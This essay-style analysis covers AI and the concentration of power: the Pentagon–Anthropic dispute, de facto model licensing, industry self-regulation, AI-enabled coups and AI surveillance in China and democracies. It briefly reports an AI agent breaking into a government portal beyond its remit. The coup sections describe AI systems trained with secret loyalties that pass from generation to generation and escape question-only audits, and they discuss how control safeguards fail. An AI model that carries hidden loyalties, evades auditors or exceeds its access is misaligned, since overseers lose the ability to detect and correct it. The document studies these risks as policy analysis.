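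The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but objected to a much wider punishment. The judges disagreed about whether Anthropic posed a special risk, and both views have some force, because Anthropic cannot interfere with a model that the Pentagon already runs but decides how to train the next one.

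Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) puts the government's case well, arguing that a supplier cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", and that people accountable to the public should set the terms of war. Amodei answered that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote existing surveillance law. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

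Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, so its refusal was hardly a veto. A refusal would be closer to a veto if one company were far ahead of the rest, and Thayer's objection would then be much stronger.

The Pentagon was exercising legitimate control over military policy when it stopped buying Claude. An early analysis in Lawfare described some real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a vendor, but also serious legal problems with the government's response. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Instead it tried to cut the company off from every military contractor. Lin found that it did so to punish criticism, which would make this a clear case of a government weakening the checks on its power.

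A court did stop the wider punishment, first ruling after 27 days and issuing its final ruling after six months. But this depended on the company being able to afford to sue a government that was also its customer. The appeals court deferred to the government during a military conflict, which suggests that some judges would also defer to a government that cited an AI race.

### Export controls and testing before release

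An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

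The government can answer that the order requires no licence and that companies take part by choice. But it is hard to refuse a request from a government that can make a company withdraw its best products. Even a compulsory system need not be sinister, since governments already test medicines and aircraft before companies may sell them, and it is reasonable to inspect a model that could help attackers. Export law is less suited to the task, because it is meant to control what foreigners obtain, and withdrawing a model goes further than that. But an online service may have no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones.

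The June measures are best seen as ordinary security regulation with too few safeguards against abuse, so their procedure is more worrying than their aim. A licensing system is accountable if officials publish their criteria, give reasons and face appeals. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. The withdrawal lasted only 19 days, barely long enough for a court to act. The president had publicly denounced Anthropic in February. This doesn't show that officials were retaliating, but without published criteria nobody outside the government can rule it out.

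### Self-regulation at the White House

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six AI companies signed on 29 September, leaves much more to the companies. Each company hires an outside auditor that reports to a committee of the company's own board, and no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*. Companies listed on a stock exchange also pay their own auditors, but they must publish the audited accounts, and a regulator can punish false ones.

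President Trump defended letting tech firms police their own AI development, saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote experts on both sides. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race's dynamics would reduce the risks.

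Companies can act on voluntary promises at once, and they know their systems best, but they also have reasons to hide failures. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A few days later, OpenAI published a protocol for reporting incidents, with a list of past cases that did not include this one. One such episode could be disorganisation, but a deliberate pattern would fit Glasius's definition of an authoritarian practice.

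The race with China influenced the politics of the accord. On the day of the signing, Trump said there would be no "second place" in the race and promised never to stifle AI. The two countries had agreed the week before on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he said he saw little reason to cooperate further while America was ahead.

Congress did not fill the gap. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Johnson told reporters technological progress had made an earlier House report's proposals obsolete. If lawmakers treat rapid AI progress as a reason not to legislate, faster progress will mean less oversight.

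The accord is better described as a missed chance to create a check than as the removal of one, since it leaves existing checks in place. Some members of Congress have already tried to override state AI laws, and the accord would help erode checks if Congress used it as a reason to do so. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) objects more broadly that companies deploy extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent. Better audits would not resolve this objection, because they concern how safely a company builds a system, not whether the public wants it.

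OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been meeting since July to set up an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Görgen reports that they plan to launch it by early 2027 and that it would define how companies report incidents. Common standards could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but the body would also let three companies write rules for everyone else.

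### One project or many

Trying to stop a race by merging the competitors into a single project raises the same problem on a larger scale. But a single project would have no competitor to fear, so its managers could pause for a year to investigate a worrying result. They would have one set of model weights to protect instead of five, and overseers would know where to look. These are strong arguments for merging to anyone who thinks accidents or theft are the main danger.

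A national project would have these advantages only within one country, and might frighten foreign governments into racing harder. Katzke and Futerman add that centralising the work for security would make it more vulnerable to a single attack. An international project that included China would avoid much of this, especially if member governments could each veto dangerous steps, but it would be the hardest to arrange. The treaty that Katzke and Futerman favour is less ambitious because states would only have to refrain from building superintelligence, not build it together.

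Nobody outside a single project could correct its mistakes or resist its leaders, as with Bostrom's singleton. Unhappy engineers would have no rival laboratory to join, and auditors might have no independent model good enough to detect a secret loyalty in the project's AI. Dividing authority among committee members may not help for long. Stead and Hobbs observe that political and business leaders have historically relied on senior colleagues who could challenge them, but that a leader with loyal AI might no longer need such colleagues.

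Those alternatives remain when there are several projects. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms, so one company could not decide military policy. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, which staff of a single government project would have found much harder. But having several projects also strengthens the incentive to race and, in most circumstances, raises the risk of an accident.

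Suppose each AI project has a 10 percent chance of coming under the control of someone who would abuse it, independently of the others. With five projects, the chance that this happens to at least one is 41 percent, but the chance that it happens to a majority is below 1 percent. Five projects are therefore safer than one if the other four can contain an abused system, but more dangerous if one abused system can do irreparable harm. In reality the chances are not independent, since one government might seize all five. One project might also get so far ahead that the others could no longer contain it.

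Shared access is a middle course, in which a few organisations build the strongest models but many people can use them. Courts, legislators, journalists and smaller countries could then check a government's claims with AI as good as its own, without training dangerous systems of their own. The idea has some diplomatic support. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 10 November (Government.nl, 2026) calls for advanced AI that is "widely available to all" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone.

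But access is a weak check if the people it should restrain can take it away. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the US government, but it made the agreement with the General Services Administration, an executive agency. Congress and the courts would have more secure access if they had their own contracts and computing power, and if only a judge could cut them off. Stead and Hobbs also note that a developer could make its systems widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit. And some models may be too dangerous for anyone but vetted inspectors to use.

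Governments can also slow a race without merging the competitors. A common limit on companies' research speed, like the one in Gan's model, would leave them independent, which makes it more attractive than a single project if regulators can enforce it. The regulator would become very powerful, because it could decide which company moved ahead. It would need published rules and courts that could overrule it within days, and the US government has so far been much less open than that about its testing framework.

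## How a small group could use AI to seize a state

Secrecy, emergency powers and pressure on companies can weaken the checks on a government, but seizing a state by force also requires people to carry out illegal orders, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse. Some researchers argue that AI could do their work instead, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a coup.

### Why coups depend on people

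Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes two kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers order troops to seize important buildings, then announce a new government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their own power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters. This can take years, and there may be no single day on which democracy ends. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

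Both kinds of coup require cooperation. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on the political scientist Milan Svolik, who explains why rulers both need and fear armed forces. Some rulers respond by counterbalancing, which means dividing armed power among separate organisations so that no single one can easily take over.

Plotters have to win over enough of these forces, or at least keep them from fighting back. Naunihal Singh studied how they do this in *Seizing Power* (2014), using 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts, according to the Naval War College, where he teaches. Soldiers cannot easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of the book. Each soldier therefore tries to join the side he or she expects the others to join, regardless of what they think of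 the government. Plotters can win by making their victory look certain, which is why they have often seized radio stations.

Suppose an army has ten battalions. One supports a coup and nine oppose it, but each of the nine will fight only if it expects at least four others to fight too. If the nine know how the others feel, they resist and the coup fails. If each believes that the others have accepted the new government, they all stay in their barracks and the coup succeeds. Some real coups have needed fewer soldiers than a battalion. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

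People can also refuse to cooperate after a coup. Davidson describes another case in Ghana, where discontent was so widespread that the military rulers eventually handed power back. Officials can refuse too, but this may only cause a delay. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon, but a third official then carried out the order.

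### Three substitutes for human supporters

Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. When they published in April 2025, they thought AI was too limited to help much with a coup. It has since become far better at software and research, but much of their argument still depends on machines that can do a soldier's work.

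An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, so in some situations the robots follow an illegal order. The leader need not be planning a coup when he asks for this, since most leaders would like staff who do what they are told. The opportunity to misuse the robots may come years later.

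Davidson thinks American law might allow such an army, because the framers of the Constitution meant to limit a president's control over the military but did not foresee robot soldiers. Opponents could not easily respond with their own AI, because the government decides what software runs on its machines.

Obedient machines would change the contest that Singh describes. A plotter has to convince soldiers that everyone else is joining, but would not have to convince machines that were already loyal to the plotter. Davidson thinks that even 10 percent of an automated army could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Instructing machines to do nothing in a political crisis helps whoever moves first, even though it may sound like the safest option. But machines could also make a coup harder. In the example of the ten battalions, nine battalions of machines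 built to defend the lawful government would resist regardless of what the plotters broadcast, because they would not be swayed by a soldier's fear of picking the losing side.

The head of an AI company has no legal right to command an army, so the AI's loyalty to him would have to be secret. Davidson and colleagues worry most about executives who have replaced their researchers with AI. Each generation of AI could then build that loyalty into the next without any engineer knowing, until it reached the systems that armed forces buy.

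*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors who can only question the model may miss them. It also describes a leading public model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior was discovered, and it may not have been deliberate.

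These findings make hidden loyalties credible, but a coup would require much more. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes loyalties that make a model take one fixed action after a narrow trigger from those that let it judge when and how to help. A loyalty useful in a political crisis would probably have to be the second kind, and it would have to survive years of retraining and testing.

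A few people could also have much better AI than everyone else. Companies have good reasons to restrict access to the most dangerous abilities, but a chief executive could demand an exemption to work faster, and a president could demand one for national security. If AI replaced their researchers, only a handful of people might know what the best systems could do.

Davidson is less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. He thinks its most obvious use would be to get advice on how to install loyal systems elsewhere. AI may become good at persuasion early, and he recalls studies in which it was nearly as persuasive as the most persuasive people. He expects good strategic planning to take longer, because it is harder to train a model on complicated political situations than on coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

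Davidson and colleagues use a fictional story set in 2030 to show how the three dangers could combine. The US government merges the country's most advanced AI work into one project, and its director gradually replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outsiders test those systems but don't detect the secret loyalty, because their own AI is far weaker. The army then deploys the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House.

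An AI race gives people reasons to take each of the steps that could lead to a coup. Fear of a rival leads a government to merge its AI projects and keep their work secret, which leaves fewer people with access to the best systems. An army that fears falling behind may deploy machines before anyone has decided what they should do if their orders conflict with the law. It may also have to buy from the one developer that is far ahead, even if nobody else can check its work. Objections that these steps make a coup easier may sound speculative compared with the threat from a real rival.

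A coup with AI might not require robots. In another story by Davidson and colleagues, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers with superior hacking tools take it over and use it to tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. Plotters once made the same bluff by radio, but this message would come from a source that soldiers consult every day and trust.

### How far armed forces have automated

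On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single headquarters for the American military's scattered drone programmes. He promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). Each branch of the armed forces will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

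An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. According to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials in charge wrote that if it does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

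The plan is good evidence that the United States wants to automate quickly, but it doesn't describe an army without soldiers. Hegseth's comparisons were mainly about cheap, mass-produced drones and robots that could defeat expensive older weapons. The milestones Vincent lists concern careers, legal authority and appointments, not what a machine should do with an unlawful order. A single headquarters could make it easier to impose the same software and rules on every drone, though it wouldn't necessarily give one person control of them all.

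The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much militaries now use AI to help choose targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Palantir's AI-enabled system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

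Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). As long as that is true, somebody can still refuse. But a person who has to approve targets quickly and relies on software to describe them has less chance to notice that an order is wrong. The ability to refuse could therefore become much less useful even while a human still makes the final decision.

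Governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Other outlets were less positive. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the effort to set rules had stalled, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and said it leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

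The American command is due to start about a year before the experts finish, so the rules will probably come too late to affect how it is set up. Rules on the conduct of war might also do little to prevent a coup, because they don't have to specify who commands the machines at home.

### Objections and replies

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail, because concentrated power alone does not show that disempowerment would be permanent. For coups, these means include soldiers who refuse orders, courts, elections, strikes and other people's AI.

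More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but the armies of mature democracies rarely even attempt one. Davidson and colleagues think this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If they are right, we can infer little from this record about armies of machines, which would have only the loyalties that people built into them. The record is also not evidence that machine armies would make coups common, because no such army has existed.

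A long history of democracy doesn't guarantee safety from a coup, even when the soldiers are human. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes Chile, where a coup in 1973 ended 46 years of democratic rule and led to 17 years of military dictatorship. President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36 to 44 percent six months earlier, but the army still overthrew him. Chile is only one exception to the general record, but that record is less reassuring about executive coups. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites research that democracies now erode more often because leaders expand their own power than because of classic coups, and Davidson points to Hungary as well as Venezuela.

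Armed forces also adopt new weapons cautiously. Commanders have strong reasons not to buy machines that somebody else might control, and they already look for foreign sabotage. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a successful cyberattack on an automated army would give the attacker control of it, not just disable it. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition could overcome this caution and that a plotter might need only part of the army.

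Such caution would probably protect an army better against a hidden flaw than against a president who openly demands obedience. A commander who found a foreign backdoor in a drone would reject it, but might accept software that put the president's orders first, because it would look like the normal chain of command.

A company trying to seize a state would have to overcome its own government. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its weapons to stage a coup. He thinks this is because soldiers operate the weapons and several companies supply them, so a manufacturer would need the help of both soldiers and competitors. Advanced AI could remove both obstacles if machines replaced the soldiers and one developer were far ahead of its competitors.

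The company would still face technical difficulties. Somebody might discover the loyalty five years later by testing a stored copy of the model with a better method. An army would also use hundreds of specialised systems rather than one general model, and it is unclear whether a company could make them all controllable without a contractor or an officer noticing. The chief executive might worry that a model trained to hide its loyalty from others was hiding different aims from him. Davidson thinks this worry would deter only an executive who already took such risks seriously, because the company might have better tests than anyone else and trust their results.

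A company could gain power more easily through the government's dependence on its AI, as in Project Fortress, than through a coup. A president could stage a coup more easily than a company could, because a president can openly ask for loyal machines and claim a legal right to command them.

Opponents of a coup might use their own AI to stop it. This would work best if their systems were about as good as the plotters' and people still ran the army and the civil service. It would work much less well against a leader whose machines already did the government's work. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force, because AI could replace the people who stopped working. Ghana's military rulers, by contrast, gave up power partly because they needed the cooperation of people who were dissatisfied with them.

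### Safeguards

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules on how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce them, and enough openness for others to intervene. They want these in place before AI can give meaningful help with a coup. Much of their advice concerns four ways in which somebody could gain control of automated force:

| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One leader commands the machines | Divide command among many officers, or require several approvals | Decisions in war may take longer |
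| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Buy from several developers and audit their models | The systems may share a common origin |
| Somebody hacks military AI | Use the best AI to secure critical systems before releasing it widely | The first defenders also learn the weaknesses |
| Somebody secretly builds an army | Put AI weapons research under the oversight of several parts of government | Ordinary robot factories could switch to weapons |

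Divided command is the automated version of counterbalancing. The rule is that no single person should control enough machines to stage a coup, but it is hard to say how far a government should divide command to meet it. After Dahomey, it is difficult to argue that any particular fraction of an army is safely small. The outcome depends on whether the rest would resist, so the rule also has to cover what the other machines do in a crisis. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* similarly argues that dividing control over digital systems helps only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery.

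AI could also refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should, which would restore some of the protection that human refusal provides. Developers could write this rule into the published documents that describe how their models should behave. But somebody has to decide what the law requires when a president and a court disagree. If AI systems always deferred to one committee, that committee could stage a coup, but if they followed only the exact wording of the law, a leader could search for a loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Davidson suggests training AI to predict how judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. A reasonable officer might approach the question this way, but the standard is hard to define precisely.

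A perfectly law-abiding army could also make bad laws and bad governments harder to escape. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States exists because colonists illegally broke away from Britain. Today, people don't have to decide in advance what soldiers would do if, for example, California tried to secede with wide public support. Automating the army would force them to decide, perhaps without realising it.

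Davidson and colleagues also mention a simpler rule, under which autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens and only the human army could deal with a domestic revolt. A machine can apply this rule with much less legal judgement. The rule would be stronger if it covered deployment as well as shooting, since robots could surround a parliament without firing.

Audits for hidden loyalties depend heavily on what auditors can examine. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who gave several teams a model with a hidden objective. Teams that could examine its training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors may therefore need the data and code that companies guard most closely, and that a government in an AI race may classify. Davidson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work of building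 a model among separate teams, so that nobody could insert a loyalty alone.

A leader determined to take power could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues think the safeguards would still help, because many people would attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity. They add that powerful people all have a reason to support such protections, since none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. That is true, but people who fear a rival's coup may also put their own allies in charge of the AI.

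Buying AI from several suppliers would make it easier to catch or contain a secret loyalty. Independent developers could audit one another's models, and Davidson suggests that one company's AI might operate a robot while another's could shut it down. This arrangement would be much better at preventing a company from commanding a robot army than at preventing it from disabling one. Suppose each company's AI independently has a one-in-20 chance of a secret loyalty. The chance that both have one is one in 400, but the chance that at least one does is almost one in ten, and a disloyal system with access to the off-switch could stop loyal robots from resisting a coup.

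A government with several suppliers is also harder for any one of them to restrain. Davidson and colleagues want companies to include limits on use in their government contracts, because a government cannot change a contract by itself. But it can turn to other vendors, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic. Contracts would be a stronger check if all the leading developers insisted on the same limits, or if Congress wrote the limits into law.

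## How AI strengthens repression, and whether a regime could become permanent

Rulers who have seized a state still have to control a population that far outnumbers them. Older police states relied on many officers and informers, who cost money, made people distrust one another and could turn on the ruler. AI can do part of their work. Most of the evidence on how well it does so comes from China and covers protests and arrests over a few years. Whether AI could keep a regime in power permanently is much more speculative.

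### How AI makes repression cheaper

Police can identify a protester without a witness by using software to compare faces on street cameras with a database of identity photographs. They can also search travel records and messages for signs of who might join a protest, in order to stop it before it starts. Censors can filter posts automatically, and ticket machines can enforce travel bans by blocking sales. Feldstein, in *How Dictators’ Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders’ Choices*, describes a new wave of repression that combines targeted surveillance, internet blocking and disinformation to prevent mass demonstrations.

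Some of this repression needs little AI. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that links population databases with identity checks at hotels, stations and internet cafés. If someone on a blacklist books a ticket to Beijing to present a complaint, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop them.

Accuracy matters in software that identifies potential protest organisers, because such people are rare. Suppose a city of 100,000 people contains 100 organisers, and the software correctly flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, the police have about 1,090 suspects, of whom about one in 12 is an organiser. Reducing that error rate to 0.1 percent leaves about 190 suspects, almost half of whom are organisers.

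### Fewer benefits, more arrests

Xu argues that better information changes how a dictator treats the whole population. Dictators stay in power partly through repression and partly through co-optation, giving people benefits in exchange for support. Dictators who cannot tell radical opponents from moderate, mildly unhappy citizens have to spend money on nearly everyone to keep the moderates from joining the radicals. With better information, they can identify the radicals and arrest them instead.

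In the example of the city, suppose that keeping the moderates content costs $10 a person each year, or $1 million in total, and that detaining a suspect costs $2,000. Providing the benefits is cheaper than detaining 1,090 suspects, which would cost about $2.2 million, but more expensive than detaining 190, which would cost $380,000. When arrests are cheaper, people who never considered protesting lose out too, because the ruler has less reason to pay for their clinics and schools.

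Xu tested this theory on about 2,860 Chinese counties. Around 40 prefectures, the administrative areas above counties, had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending on police, prosecutors and courts changed in the two groups, so that lasting differences between them would not affect the result. Spending rose 11.6 percent more in the counties that had the system early. A second method, which allows for the possibility that repressive places adopted the system sooner, gave 3.6 percent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits on the effect.

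The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. Using records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, Xu found that each pilot area detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other areas. Xu describes this as almost a doubling, because the average was 0.13.

Welfare spending grew more slowly where the surveillance system was complete. The shortfall across welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security, so local governments were not just shifting money to security.

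These results support Xu's theory, but they are mainly about databases and cameras. Facial recognition came late in the period, and the first phase hardly used it. The gap in political prisoners had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but could not test which explanation was true. The first would mean that surveillance had worked, and the second that it was becoming less effective.

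### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 episodes of unrest that news media reported in China from 2014 to 2020 with 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition firms. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because police buy more AI where there is more unrest, it is hard to tell whether the technology works.

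Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm affects whether people in a given city join in, but it is unrelated to what the police there bought the year before. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, weather that favours protest should lead to less protest in cities where the police already have more AI.

They found that an additional standard deviation of AI bought by police reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter, and by about half where police had also bought cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, so the result is probably not due to places with more police AI having more modern local governments.

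The estimate is imprecise. With all the controls included, the usual margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of just over half. Although the weather is random, the AI purchases are not, so some other feature of the places that bought AI could explain part of the result. The study also measures reported unrest, which can fall while people remain just as angry.

Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is modest evidence that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people.

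The firms benefited too. Within two years of a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had released about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent. Many were for commercial customers, and the firm became about three times as likely to start exporting. Security agencies hold data that firms can use to train better systems, so repression can encourage innovation that makes repression more effective. Many economists had expected autocracies to fall behind because they frighten innovators. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, and they say the cycle could break, for example if investors feared that the government would seize their property.

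These data end before language models could read and summarise text well. A security service could use such a model to search every message it intercepts, which no police force has enough staff to do. The Chinese results may therefore understate what AI now makes possible.

People may not object much to being watched. Xu's later research found that digital surveillance deters political participation but is unobtrusive enough to expand without much resistance, according to a Rutgers talk announcement (2022). In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) use two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people to explain reactions to surveillance by how intrusive a measure is and whether people know that the state means to control them. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that surveillance makes people in China follow everyday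 rules more closely, but that this effect fades once people get used to being watched and reconsider the risk of breaking the rules.

### Selling surveillance abroad

A government can use AI for repression without being near the front of the AI race, because it can buy a finished system. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215.

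Democracies buy a lot of this technology. Among the 100 largest economies, the average strong democracy made 18.2 purchases, while the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5. But strong democracies are richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. Compared with their purchases of products such as robots, autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI than one would expect. They also buy from different suppliers:

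| Average purchases per country | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Autocracies and weak democracies buy more surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest, and their elections tend to become less fair at about the same time. Beraja and colleagues found no such decline in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems. The surveillance AI may not have caused the decline, since a government determined to stay in power may buy it and harass the opposition as parts of one plan. The study also counts sales that companies announced, so it doesn't show how governments used the systems or whether they worked.

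### Similar systems in democracies

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from six countries. They traced each system from the first idea to its current use, looking for features that make authoritarian practices easier, such as weak oversight or pooled data from many agencies. They expected these features to differ considerably between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division.

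The Moscow metro introduced a facial recognition system called Sfera as a convenient way to pay. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and former protesters reported arrests before public holidays when nobody had planned a demonstration. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities combine medical, utility, location and other records on the Uyghur minority in one policing platform. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but simple rules determine whom the police detain, so mass repression does not require better AI.

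The democratic cases have some of the same weaknesses. The American company Flock Safety has number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Officers must record why they search its data, but many entries are too vague to audit. Informal sharing also helps federal agencies avoid state limits. British police use facial recognition vans without a specific law to govern them. The Israeli army says analysts check the targets its Lavender system recommends in Gaza, but according to investigative reports, they spent about 20 seconds on each.

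We can't use this comparison to judge how much democracy affects the outcome, because Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse, left those that prevent it for later research, and chose systems with enough public documentation to study. Their cases do suggest that what happens after a system starts depends partly on the government. Amsterdam tested software for detecting welfare fraud, found that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens, and dismantled it after several audits. Officials have not formally dismantled any of the other five systems. The American and British systems were still expanding, so democracy does not guarantee that anyone will stop such systems. A leader who wanted to weaken a democracy with these systems would already have the cameras and databases to use.

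### The dictator's information problem

Surveillance helps dictators find opponents, but they also need to know whether their policies are working and what officials are really doing, and frightened people do not tell them. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI and authoritarian rule suit each other, and the political scientist Henry Farrell has been disputing this since. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) calls Harari usefully wrong because Harari's 2018 article brings together several common misconceptions.

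Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI distorts dictators' decisions and makes dictators more dangerous. They think it can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). Part of the mechanism, which Farrell had explained earlier in *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, is that machine learning can magnify biases already in its data.

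Suppose 40 percent of a province opposes a new policy, but three-quarters of those opponents keep quiet. A model trained on what people say will estimate opposition at 10 percent. If the police then arrest some critics and nine-tenths of the opponents keep quiet, the estimate will fall to 4 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. The ruler may conclude that the policy is becoming popular and extend it. In a democracy, people harmed by a biased system can complain in public or go to court, which gives officials a chance to notice the error.

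In a related argument about censorship, the political scientist Eddie Yang says that the more a government represses people, the less their posts reveal, and the less a model can learn from those posts about what dissent looks like.

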